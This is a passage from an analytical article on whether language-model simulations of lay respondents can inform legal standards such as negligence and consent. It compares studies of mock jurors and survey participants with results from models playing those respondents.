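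Too little spread in simulated answers can distort experiments as well as polls. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stand in for the participants in 15 social science studies. The models got the direction of an effect right about four times in five but greatly overstated its size. Researchers usually measure the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. If a clearer price label moves the average rating by half a point and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the effect is 0.25. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same half point becomes an effect of 1. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large, and the three models' errors averaged between 1.25 and 3.90.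 A litigant could use such a simulation to make a trivial change in wording appear to have a large effect.

A model may also do well on old surveys because the results were in its training data. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, 2026) ruled this out by registering GPT-4.1's predictions before a 2026 survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county began. For each of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, they gave the model that person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions, and asked it to answer 22 new questions as that person.

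The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Half of its averages were within 0.06 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1. It was much worse at ranking questions by how much people's answers varied, with a correlation of 0.31, whereas two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.92. It also predicted too little variance, averaging 0.06 against 0.10 in the real answers. The researchers had set the temperature to 0.3, which would itself remove some variety. Still, a court shouldn't take near-unanimity among simulated people as evidence that real people agree. The simulation didn't always identify the majority correctly either. It predicted that 64 per cent of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5 per cent had.

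Part of the problem comes from predicting individuals from limited information. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary statistical models also narrow the range of answers when they do this. Suppose 70 per cent of shoppers would excuse the shop, whatever their age or background. The best single guess for every shopper is "excuse", so even a forecaster who knew public opinion perfectly would report that 100 per cent excuse the shop if they had to name one answer per person. A language model could avoid this by varying its answers in the right proportions, but Jang and colleagues found with their 70/30 targets that tuned models are bad at this.

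### Asking for percentages

A researcher can instead ask the model how answers would divide. Chen and colleagues tried both approaches with four models on ten questions from an American survey and 16 from a survey of 63 countries. Given a person's demographic profile, the models gave either one answer or a probability for every option. The researchers combined the results and measured their distance from the human answers by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no overlap. On the American survey, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 for probabilities. On the world survey, it was 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers and about 0.04 for probabilities, excluding the smallest model, which mostly failed to return usable probabilities.

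The models were still poor at predicting what a particular person would say. On the American survey, none did better than predicting the most common answer among people with the same demographic details. This weakness matters less to a court than to a marketing firm, because the reasonable person standard does not describe any actual individual.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain with 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. Base and tuned models played individual respondents and also estimated the percentages directly. The study used SimBench's distance measure to calculate the average distance from the human answers, which was 0.271 for a uniform guess.

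| Model | Base, playing respondents | Tuned, playing respondents | Tuned, giving percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.185 |

All three tuned models did much worse than the uniform guess when they played respondents, even at a temperature of 1.5, but two of them beat it when they gave percentages. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model treats a request for percentages as a factual question, which an assistant should answer from what it knows. In role play, by contrast, every simulated person sounds like the same assistant.

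Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model tested only on percentages, had the lowest distance, 0.142, which is a score of about 48 by SimBench's method. The best models in SimBench had already scored about 60 on questions from the same Pew panel, so this result doesn't show clear progress, though the economic questions may have been harder.

A court would most obviously use percentages to tell a one-sided question from a close one. A judge in the spill case could ask what share of people would accept a wait of five minutes, then ten, twenty and sixty, and see where acceptance drops. That would be more useful than a single answer of "ten minutes". But an error like Claude's would be 14 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. If the model estimated that 60 per cent of people would excuse the shop, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74. Some errors would be larger than average, so the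 estimate couldn't settle which side had a narrow majority.

A model's percentages can also contradict its single answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three open models to predict opinion in particular countries. On 37 per cent of the questions, the option a model gave the highest percentage differed from the one it would choose if asked for a single answer. Neither method was consistently better at finding the most common human answer. A lawyer who preferred one result could choose the wording that produced it, so a judge would need to ask both ways and disclose any conflict.

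Models' written percentages can also be spread too evenly. In the same study, entropy averaged 0.77 for people's answers, 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' direct answers, and 0.83 to 0.87 for their written percentages. One model matched Mongolian opinion better than that of almost any other country, despite having seen hardly any Mongolian text, because Mongolian answers were spread almost evenly. A forecast of deep disagreement may therefore reflect a lack of information about the public.

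### Questions nobody has polled

Court cases often depend on facts that no pollster has asked about, and models may be weakest there. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one simulation came within about two points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval rating and on voting intentions for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published the comparison through Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) had three models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, fill in missing answers to two surveys about vehicles. When the models were given half of a person's answers or fewer, all three did better on the survey whose data were freely available online. Memorised data may not be the only reason,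 because the other survey covered a more specialised subject.

More training on human answers might help. With about 3,000 examples, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) brought the diversity of models' answers within 10 per cent of the human level in a typical case. Ye and colleagues trained a model to match the averages and spread in published experiments, and cut its average error in effect size to 0.22. But in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), training on the World Values Survey made models more accurate while further reducing the spread of their answers. The most accurate model kept only half of the human spread. These studies used different measures of diversity, and it isn't clear which result would apply to a question about a spill.

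Polling organisations are cautious about simulated answers. The Pew Research Center interviews only real people to find out what the public thinks. Gallup sees some promise in using simulated answers to test draft questions before putting them to people. A litigant could similarly use a model to decide which questions to put to a proper survey, if the case was worth enough to pay for one. The grocery case probably wouldn't justify the expense, so the judge would have no human answers to check the model's percentages against.

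## Negligence: common practice against the cost of a precaution

Human answers exist for one broad question about negligence, which is whether people judge a defendant by what others in the same position do or by what it would have cost to prevent the harm. Jaeger put this question to mock jurors in 2021, and Arbel later put it to language models. The models ranked the two considerations in the same order as the jurors but weighted them very differently.

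The cost test is the economic version of the normative account. Lawyers write it as a formula, which they trace to Hand and the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A defendant who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution (its "burden"), P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an extra floor check would save a shop from a 2 per cent yearly chance of a fall that costs $150,000. The expected loss is $3,000. If the check costs $2,000 a year, the shop is negligent to skip it. If it costs $4,000, the shop can skip it and pay nothing when somebody falls.

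### Jaeger's mock jurors

Jaeger wrote four short lawsuits in which a company decides against a precaution and somebody gets hurt. One moves *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the 1837 fire case, to the American West. A company called Menlove Farms stores hay near its neighbour's land and chooses not to buy a drying machine. The damp hay catches fire and destroys several of the neighbour's barns. Going without the machine raises the risk of a fire by 1 per cent, and a fire would do $5 million of damage, so the expected loss is $50,000. The machine costs $25,000 in one version and $75,000 in another. Either 10 or 90 per cent of companies in the same position would have bought one, depending on the version.

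Ninety-nine American adults, recruited online, each judged all four lawsuits, one for each combination of the two facts. They read a standard Delaware jury instruction, gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the verdict and confidence into what he calls a 21-point scale. A verdict of "not negligent" scored 10 minus the person's confidence, and a verdict of "negligent" scored 11 plus the confidence, so ratings ran from 0 to 21.

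The average rating was 15.25 when 90 per cent of companies would have taken the precaution and 10.27 when only 10 per cent would have, a difference of 4.98 points. The share of negligence verdicts was 77 per cent in the first case and 49 per cent in the second. Cost mattered far less. The average rating was 13.31 for defendants who had skipped a precaution worth its cost and 12.20 for those who had skipped one that was not, a difference of 1.1 points. If cost had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about 13 per cent of the time, so Jaeger did not count it as significant.

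That result doesn't rule out a small effect of cost, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.35 to 2.56 points. Jaeger's second experiment makes such an effect look less likely. He worried that the contrast between 10 and 90 per cent in how common the precaution was had been more striking than the contrast between $25,000 and $75,000 in its cost, so he gave 111 new participants a much wider price gap. The hay dryer now cost either $5,555 or $450,000, against the same expected loss of $50,000. Cost still made almost no difference, and the averages differed slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected, at 13.53 when the precaution was worth its price and 13.70 when it was not. How common the precaution was still shifted ratings by about three points.

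Common practice only partly explained people's verdicts. In the first experiment, 42 per cent found the defendant negligent even when the precaution was both rare and too expensive to be worthwhile. Only 19 of the 99 participants followed common practice in all four of their verdicts, and only five followed cost in all four.

In two further experiments Jaeger dropped the cost information and varied the share of others who would have avoided the accident. One of them used individual defendants, some of whom had failed to see or hear something or had reacted too slowly. The average ratings were 6.6, 6.8, 9.0, 9.9 and 13.7 when the share was 0, 10, 25, 50 and 90 per cent. These averages are consistent with a fairly steady climb, whereas blame should jump somewhere around 50 per cent if "reasonable" meant "what most people do". Jaeger points out that the averages could hide a mixture of people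 who use different thresholds.

The Delaware instruction may have encouraged reliance on common practice. Jaeger accepts that standard negligence instructions, with their references to ordinariness, suit a common-practice test better than an economic one, though he doubts that new wording would change jurors' minds. Training apparently can, since nearly all the students in a small class taking joint degrees in law and economics applied the economic test when he tried out the materials on them.

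### Seven models in place of the jurors

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the first experiment using what he calls a silicon randomised controlled trial. In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions at random, so that on average the groups differ only in the thing under study. Arbel treats each session with a model as a participant and assigns it to a condition at random. He runs the sessions through a programming interface that keeps no memory between them.

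Each session includes only one version of the hay story, because a model given both could infer that the researcher expected different answers and answer accordingly.

To make the answers more realistic, a persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular person, such as a married woman of 61 with a high school education, a mainline Protestant faith, Democratic leanings and an IQ of 102. Arbel counts a replication as successful if the model's ratings shift in the same direction as people's when the facts change, and if the shift is too large to put down to chance. He does not require a 6 from a model to mean the same as a 6 from a person.

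Seven models judged four stories as each of 99 personas, then repeated the same number of trials without personas. Arbel kept 5,529 of the 5,544 planned trials and discarded the rest because a program could not read the answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The table compares his results with Jaeger's. The cost column shows how much higher ratings were when the precaution was worth its price.

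| Who judged | Shift from commonness | Shift from cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first experiment | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 to 1 |
| People, second experiment | 3.02 | −0.18 | none |
| Seven models, with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Seven models, without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 to 1 |

With personas, six of the seven models responded more strongly to common practice than to cost, as people did. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose response to cost was unusually large. But the models reacted about twice as strongly as people to common practice and four times as strongly to cost, so the ratio of the first effect to the second was about half what it was in people.

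This comparison exaggerates the gap between the models and people a little, because Jaeger's participants judged four cases in a row, while each model session judged one. Jaeger also reported people's ratings for the first case they saw, and there commonness made a difference of 6.0 points. The models' difference is about 60 per cent larger than that, rather than nearly double.

The majority tilt would produce some overshoot. People's negligence verdicts split 77 to 23 when the precaution was common and 49 to 51 when it was rare. Sharpening those splits as much as a temperature of 0.5 does would turn 77 per cent into 92 and 49 into 48, widening the gap between the two conditions from 28 percentage points to 44. A model can therefore exaggerate the effect of a fact just by giving the more common verdict too often.

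But sharpening should enlarge both effects by roughly the same factor, and the cost effect grew much more. Arbel offers two explanations. Models may have learned from legal texts that cost ought to matter, and so give it more weight than lay people do. Or people may care about cost a little, but Jaeger's sample was too small to detect it. If the true human effect were 2.56, at the top of the confidence interval, the human ratio would be about 2 to 1 and the models' ratio would be nearly right. Arbel suggests repeating the human study with more participants. Jaeger's second experiment, where a far wider price gap had no effect, favours the first explanation.

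Another possibility is that the models responded to both crucial facts because the stories drew attention to them. Each story ended by listing the two facts and telling the reader to assume they were true, which someone sitting an exam would take as a hint to use both. Jaeger's participants ignored one of them, which he took as a sign that they were not just responding to whatever he supplied.

Personas reduced the models' average error on cost from 5.64 points to 3.30 but increased their error on common practice from 3.52 to 4.72. Arbel cannot rule out that personas merely add noise, and whether a persona represents the group it describes is a separate question. The bottom row of the table may matter most to a court, because a judge who typed the hay story into a chatbot without further instructions would be consulting the version that, unlike the mock jurors, gives cost almost as much weight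 as common practice.

The choice of model matters too. Mistral Medium came closest to people, with shifts of 7.42 and 1.69, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. This result isn't enough reason for courts to use Mistral Medium for negligence, because Arbel could identify it as the closest only by comparing it with Jaeger's human results, and other models came closest in Arbel's experiment on deception.

For a claim about language models in general, the sample is also small, at seven models. Running one model 99 times under different names measures that model precisely, but it doesn't add 99 independent members of the public. If each model had an even chance of matching people's ordering, at least six of the seven would match by chance alone about 6 per cent of the time. The models are hardly independent either, because their developers train on much of the same text.

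### Did the models learn how lay people think?

The models put common practice first, and Arbel boldly concludes that they must have learned from the way ordinary people argue about blame. Casebooks and treatises emphasise costs and benefits and treat custom only as evidence, so he reasons that a model reciting legal doctrine would have put cost first.

Another explanation is contamination, which occurs when a test's questions or answers are already in a model's training text. Any of the seven models could have trained on Jaeger's article, which was published in a law review in 2021 and is free online. Its abstract states that judgments depended on what other people do and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost, and its appendix includes the full stories.

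Separate sessions stop a model from comparing its answers across conditions, but they don't remove whatever the model absorbed from Jaeger in training, because every session uses the same trained model. Random assignment doesn't remove it either. When a prompt includes "90 per cent of companies", the model can give a harsh rating because it has learned the published finding, even without access to the prompts in other sessions.

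Arbel is aware of the general problem of contamination, and lists the studies he replicates among the texts a model may have seen. His main reply is that he measures shifts in ratings, not their levels. A model trained on legal texts has surely seen *Vaughan v. Menlove*, and might rate any farmer called Menlove as careless. That would raise its ratings in every version of the story, so the extra blame would cancel out when he subtracted one condition from another. This reply works well against contamination by old cases but poorly against contamination by Jaeger's article, because the article reports the shift itself.

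He also grants that he "cannot completely rule out all demand effects or other leakage", and that with so many models some of the agreement could be luck. Perhaps his best evidence is that the models got Jaeger's results wrong. A model repeating the abstract would have ignored the cost of the precaution, but these models responded to it strongly. Simple recall doesn't explain that, although a model might have learned both Jaeger's finding and the Hand formula and mixed the two.

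The contrast between lay opinion and legal doctrine is also weaker than Arbel's argument needs. The cost test dominates academic writing more than it does court decisions. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, Wright counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during five decades as a federal judge, and says he never applied it in any of them. According to Wright, other courts seldom mention the test, and it almost never explains their decisions. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors, but it also treats following or departing from custom as evidence of reasonable or unreasonable care. Standard jury instructions refer to ordinary care and don't mention the formula. A model trained only on court opinions and jury instructions might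 therefore give custom plenty of weight, so ranking custom above cost would not reveal which kind of text a model had learned from.

A cleaner test would use new stories and record the models' predictions before anyone had judged the stories, as Bafna and colleagues did with their Baltimore survey. It could also vary the share of careful companies in small steps. Jaeger's participants blamed defendants gradually more as that share rose. If a model's ratings jumped at 50 per cent instead, they would move in the right direction but would not reflect how people use common practice.

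### When a whole trade is careless

If the models had passed all of these tests, a court would know that lay people judge carelessness largely by what others do, but it would not follow that the law should judge it that way.

*The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932) concerned two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, and the masters of four other tows had already taken shelter, acting on an earlier, milder forecast or following the example of others. The two tugs missed the warning because the only radios on board were the masters' own and did not work. Their owner could point out that only one line in the business equipped its tugs with receivers.

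In this opinion, Hand wrote that common prudence is never strictly the measure of reasonable prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and courts must in the end decide what care requires. A working receiver cost little and gave the tugs protection they could get in no other way, so the appeals court held the owner liable. Hand also observed that there was no settled custom, because some tugs had radios and some did not. The court therefore did not have to condemn a practice that everybody followed, and Hand's best-known remark went further than the facts required.

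The tug owner's situation resembles Jaeger's 10 per cent condition, in which defendants fared best. The resemblance is even closer for the models, whose average rating fell by 9.71 points when a precaution went from common to rare. The low price of a radio would raise their ratings by less than half as much. An owner who could have shown the court such a simulation would have had what looked like scientific support for the excuse that Hand rejected.

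Jaeger agrees that custom cannot be the whole test, since an industry may neglect safety out of self-interest or inattention, but he defends a standard based partly on what people do. The law usually leaves reasonableness to juries so that members of a community can set its expectations for conduct. Jaeger thinks judges would defeat that purpose if they applied an idea of reasonableness that the community does not share.

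Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, reject even that. They hold that any definition based on what people do or believe is logically unacceptable. In their view, definitions based on an ethical commitment, such as maximising welfare or protecting equal freedom, have only practical problems, which lawyers can partly overcome. The United Kingdom Supreme Court reached a similar position for different reasons in a 2014 decision that Jaeger cites, calling evidence of how other people would have acted "beside the point".

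Miller and Perry's argument belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's judgments into one. Theorists list the properties a fair method should have, called axioms, and work out which methods, if any, satisfy all of them. *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*, by Miller, describes an early result by Rubinstein, who showed that no method of deriving the reasonable man from people's actual views can have several attractive properties at once unless it lets a single person dictate the answer. Miller's own model starts from a different understanding of the reasonable man and leads to what he calls the union rule, under which conduct is reasonable if at least one person finds it so. A jury would therefore have to be unanimous to find negligence. The union rule is the most inclusive view of reasonableness that still meets a basic Pareto condition,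 which in general means respecting any judgment that everybody shares.

The ordinary alternative, majority rule, can go wrong. Suppose three shoppers consider three ways a shop could deal with a spill: put up a warning cone, mop at once and leave the floor wet, or close the aisle until it is dry. The first shopper accepts only the cone, the second only the mopping, and the third only the closed aisle. Each method gets one vote out of three, so the majority rejects all of them. Under majority rule, the shop therefore has no reasonable option, even though every shopper believes it has one. The union rule avoids this by accepting all three methods, but it is very lenient toward the shop.

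Better technology would not solve the problem, because if a court asked a perfectly accurate model whether most people would find each of the three methods reasonable, the correct answer would be "no" for all of them.

Majority rule does give a usable answer when opinions line up along a single scale, as they do for minutes, prices and speeds. Suppose the shoppers differ only over how long a spill may stay on the floor, and set their limits at five, ten and thirty minutes. Two of the three accept ten minutes and only one accepts thirty, so the majority has a consistent limit of ten. Majority rule becomes unreliable when people disagree about which kind of precaution a careful person would take. A purely descriptive definition still fails, because it has to work for both kinds of question. But the spill example suggests that a court could learn something from asking people how long a hazard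 may be left in place.

Arbel's proposal does not depend on who is right about the definition, because he does not want lay opinion to decide cases. Measuring lay opinion would still show when a court departs from it, as in his example of the police search, and the judge would have to defend the departure as a choice of values. Hand did roughly this without data when he admitted that most companies in the trade did not supply radios and explained why the owner should pay anyway.

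The point matters most when a judge ends a case before trial. Jaeger imagines a court that judges reasonableness only by cost and grants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, to a defendant because the precaution would have been too expensive. The jurors would have asked what other people do, so the judge has both taken the decision from them and applied a test they would not have used. A simulation that revealed this difference might persuade the judge to let the jury hear the case.

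Still, an exaggerated baseline can make a ruling look like a departure from public opinion when it isn't. When a precaution was rare, 49 per cent of Jaeger's participants found negligence. A model that overstates the importance of common practice might predict that most people would excuse the defendant. A judge who then ruled for the victim would feel obliged to justify defying public opinion, even though about half the public would have agreed with the ruling.

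## Deception and hidden fees: lay judgment against legal doctrine

Contract and consent cases often require deciding whether somebody agreed to something, which is harder when the agreement followed a lie. Arbel gave language models two published experiments about such lies. In the experiment on consent, changing the facts shifted most models' answers in the same direction as people's. But for one of its two lies, people on average leaned towards saying that the victim had consented, while the models on average said clearly that he had not.

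### A lie about the product and a lie about the points

American courts have held for well over a century that consent obtained by fraud is no consent. On this view, a lie defeats consent if it is material, meaning that it is about something that affects the person's decision. A doctor who lies about an operation's side effects has no valid permission to operate, and a stranger who enters a house by posing as a meter reader is trespassing. The reasoning is that people cannot tell whether a proposal suits their values and preferences if they are misinformed about what it involves.

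In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Sommers surveyed Americans using more than two dozen scenarios about contracts, surgery, sex, medical research and police searches. Large majorities thought that the victim of a deliberate lie had still given valid consent, though they mostly agreed with the law that threats and incapacity defeat consent.

One of her experiments tested which lies people do count against consent. A customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip, and he plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the clerk tells him that the product is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but falsely says that the purchase will earn points. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far they agreed that he had consented.

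The table shows the average ratings that Arbel reports for Sommers's participants and for his eight models. He calculated the models' differences before rounding.

| Rating | Product lie | Points lie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered, people | 5.46 | 6.31 | 0.85 |
| How much the lie mattered, models | 5.00 | 6.41 | 1.40 |
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 | 1.04 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 | 0.35 |

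People recognised that the customer would care more about the points than the product, yet they thought he had consented more fully when the clerk lied about the points. If consent protects a person's ability to choose what he wants, the lie about the points should undermine his consent more, because he bought the product for the points and was going to give the product away.

The result is closer to other parts of the law. The common law has long distinguished fraud in the factum, a lie about the nature of the activity itself, from fraud in the inducement, a lie about something more tangential. Judges and scholars have often criticised the distinction, but Sommers found that it closely parallels what ordinary people think. On this reading, the customer who takes home a camera instead of a bicycle never agreed to that purchase, whereas the customer who gets no points did agree to the purchase,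 but because of a lie about the points.

That explanation is still a hypothesis. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that researchers need a measure of what is essential to an act that doesn't rely on people's views about consent. Otherwise, "essential" may just be a label for whichever lies people think defeat consent. One could reasonably argue that the points were the essential part of this purchase, since the customer would have been happy with almost any product that earned them.

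### Right direction, wrong side of the scale

For the replication, Arbel created 202 personas and randomly assigned each to one of the two lies. Each of the eight models then answered as every persona. Seven models rated consent higher under the points lie, and seven rated that lie as mattering more. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception on consent, with a difference of −0.10 that could easily be chance.

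If each model had an even chance of matching people, at least seven of the eight would do so about 3.5 per cent of the time. As in the negligence study, though, the models are not really independent. Each persona also kept the same lie in all eight models, so a chance difference between the two groups of personas would have affected every model. But the personas don't explain the result, because Arbel repeated the experiment without them and again found that seven models matched people on consent, while all eight matched them on importance.

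Arbel concludes that the models learned how ordinary people think about consent, because a model reciting legal doctrine would have reported less consent under the points lie. But a model could have learned the human ordering from legal texts that explain or criticise the doctrinal distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement, or from Sommers's article, which had been in print for about five years.

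The levels of the ratings are a bigger problem for a court. People's average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 for the product lie and above it for the points lie, so the average participant leaned towards "no consent" in the first case and "consent" in the second. The models' averages were far below the midpoint in both cases, so a judge who asked them whether the customer had consented despite the points lie would get a firm "no". Arbel would still count this as a successful replication, because he tests only whether the ratings move in the same direction.

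The models probably disagreed with most of Sommers's participants about the points lie. The participants' average rating for consent was 4.72, close to the 4.77 in the hidden-fee study, where 62 per cent of lay people agreed that a customer had consented. The average alone doesn't prove that most participants saw consent, since a minority with strong views can pull an average up.

Arbel suggests that the models' later training may have lowered the consent ratings. Developers train models to keep firm ethical boundaries, and a model that has learned to be careful about consent may be reluctant to find consent when somebody has lied. He calls the idea speculative and says his design cannot identify the cause, though he later labels the effect "safety alignment" as if he had established the cause. All his models had gone through preference tuning, so he could not compare them with untuned versions,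 which he recommends for future work.

The models may instead have learned the legal rule that a material lie defeats consent. Under that rule neither customer consented, which roughly matches the models' low ratings for both. Their judgment of which lie was worse would then reflect lay opinion or the older legal distinction, while the low ratings would reflect the general rule. Testing base models would help separate the two explanations, because safety tuning could hardly be the cause if base models gave equally low consent ratings.

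The importance ratings were distorted differently. Without personas, the models gave the points lie the maximum rating of 7 about 73 per cent of the time. Personas reduced this to about 42 per cent, but they did not bring the consent ratings close to people's. Arbel takes this as a sign that the two distortions have different causes.

He also measured how closely each model matched the size of the human shifts. He combined a model's error on the consent shift with its error on the importance shift:

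distance = √((error on consent shift)² + (error on importance shift)²)

Grok-4-Fast was closest at 0.65, followed by Kimi K2 at 0.91 and Mistral Medium at 1.05. DeepSeek R1 scored 2.04 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.27. A model that rated both lies identically would miss the human shifts of 1.04 and 0.85 and have a distance of about 1.34. DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than that because they greatly exaggerated how much more the points lie mattered. Without personas, GPT-5 Chat was closest. A model could have a distance of zero and still give ratings on the wrong side of the midpoint, since the formula includes only the shifts.

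### The $2.99 fee

In the other experiment, a salesperson tells a lie that the written contract contradicts. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, based it on a case the Federal Trade Commission brought in 2015. William buys a car and signs up for a five-year payment plan. The salesperson tells him he will not pay any fees and shows him a flyer for "Frank's No Fee Financing". William signs the paperwork without reading it. The terms allow the dealer to charge him $2.99 per payment, which adds up to several hundred dollars and makes the plan cost more than it saves.

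Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that a court would probably require William to pay the fees, that he consented to them, and that it is fair to make him pay. The 2019 version of the article describes 57 lay people recruited online and 57 legally trained people from Harvard and Yale law schools. Sixty-one per cent of the legally trained group were students and 39 per cent were lawyers.

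Arbel's main text also describes the Harvard and Yale group, but one of his footnotes refers to 56 lay people and 92 clerks in California courts. Those numbers may come from the version that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers published in 2020, whose abstract reports the same contrast between lay and legally trained people. The figures below are from 2019.

| Statement | Lay average | Lay people who agreed | Legally trained average | Legally trained people who agreed |
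|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court would make William pay | 5.65 | 84% | 4.35 | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 4.77 | 62% | 3.51 | 38% |
| It is fair to make him pay | 3.26 | 32% | 2.79 | 21% |

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers call the lay participants contract formalists because they gave great weight to the signed document even though the seller had lied about its contents. The legally trained group was more doubtful about enforcement and consent. The gap between the groups on fairness was small enough to be due to chance.

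The legally trained group had good reason to doubt that a court would enforce the fee. A written contract usually overrides what the parties said beforehand, but courts make an exception for fraud, and every American state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. William could still lose, however. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against borrowers whose loan officer had misdescribed a mortgage penalty, reasoning that they could and should have read the documents.

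A judge should treat the three ratings differently. A court might want to know what ordinary people think about consent and fairness. For enforcement, however, people predicted what a court would do, and a judge can't decide that by asking the public to guess. The predictions also affect the other ratings. In a later experiment, the researchers told some participants that the law in William's state might release a person from a contract if the seller had lied. Those participants were less likely to expect a court to enforce the fee, and also saw less consent and less fairness in it. Part of what looks like a lay opinion about consent may therefore be a mistaken belief about the law.

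Lay opinion about fine print could also be a poor basis for a rule. In an experiment with a similar car loan, 73 per cent of people said they would accept the fee when the fine print disclosed it, compared with 15 per cent when the contract did not mention it. A court that adopted this view would let a seller lie about its prices and protect itself with a clause that hardly anybody reads.

### Does the model answer like a consumer or a lawyer?

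Arbel could use the two groups to examine whose opinions a model's answers resemble. If models had mainly learned lawyers' views, a judge who consulted a model would be checking one legal intuition against another.

All eight models rated enforcement highest on average, then consent, then fairness. Arbel presents this as evidence that they reproduce lay formalism. But the legally trained group, as Arbel notes, ranked the three statements in the same order, so a model that answered exactly like a Harvard law student would also pass this test.

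He also found that 23 of the 24 average ratings, one for each model on each statement, were within one standard deviation of the lay average. This is an easy test to pass because lay people disagreed so much, with standard deviations of 1.75 for enforcement, 2.08 for consent and 2.01 for fairness. By the 2019 figures, all three of the legally trained group's averages also fall within one standard deviation of the lay averages.

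A better comparison is whether each model was closer to lay people or to the legally trained group. Arbel treated each model's three averages as a point in space and measured the straight-line distance to each group's averages. Five of the eight models were closer to lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained group. If each model had an even chance of being closer to either group, at least five would be closer to lay people 36 per cent of the time, so this result is very weak evidence that the models answer as lay people do. Mistral Medium was closer to the legally trained group here but came closest to the mock jurors in the negligence study, which makes it harder to choose one reliable model.

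In the separate ratings, the models' average on enforcement was not significantly different from the lay average. Their average on consent was about halfway between those of the two human groups. Their average on fairness was significantly below the lay average (p = 0.007), so the models judged the fee more harshly than ordinary people did. That does not show that the models think like lawyers, since the two human groups did not clearly differ on fairness.

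Fairness also has little influence on the overall distance. In the 2019 averages, the squared gaps between lay and legally trained people are 1.69 for enforcement, 1.59 for consent and 0.22 for fairness, so fairness accounts for only about 6 per cent of the total. Since the models were about halfway between the groups on consent, their average position is closer to lay people mainly because of enforcement. But a model might predict that a court will enforce the fee because it reproduces a popular misconception about contracts, or because it learned what some courts do from decisions like the 2005 mortgage case. The rating alone can't show which explanation is right.

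Personas moved the models' answers somewhat closer to those of lay people, by roughly a third of a point on consent and on fairness and by less on enforcement. Six of the eight models moved closer, and at least that many would do so by chance about 14 per cent of the time. A test that also considered how far each model moved gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Personas did not significantly change the models' distance from the legally trained group.

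Some of the improvement may have little to do with whom the personas describe. If personas merely make answers more varied, they will tend to pull extreme averages towards the middle of the scale. That would raise the models' low fairness ratings and bring them closer to the lay average. Arbel could test this by also giving models lawyer personas. If those moved the ratings towards the lay average too, the improvement would not depend on describing lay people. His article gives the sample for this experiment as 127 simulated participants in one place and 423, including 43 lawyers, in another.

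Furth-Matzkin and Sommers ran another experiment to separate lay from legal thinking more sharply. They varied whether the seller had lied and whether the fine print allowed the fee, then combined several ratings into a score for how far the consumer was bound to pay. For the car loan, the score was 4.34 with fine print and no lie, 4.04 with both, and 2.05 with a lie and no mention of the fee in the contract. The fine print greatly affected lay people's judgments and the lie hardly did, although a lawyer would see the lie as the main reason William might not have to pay.

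A model that matched these lay participants would therefore give nearly the same rating with or without the lie. Arbel did not vary the facts in his version of the study, so his results cannot show whether the models would do this. His usual test of direction would also work poorly here, because when people barely respond to a fact, there is no clear direction for a model to match. The model has to match the size of their response instead.

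### What a correct direction allows a user to claim

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at estimating how much it matters. In his example, a regulator is choosing between two ways to present a warning. A model might correctly predict which one consumers will find more noticeable, but it could not reliably predict whether a new disclosure would raise an average consent rating from 3.2 to 3.8.

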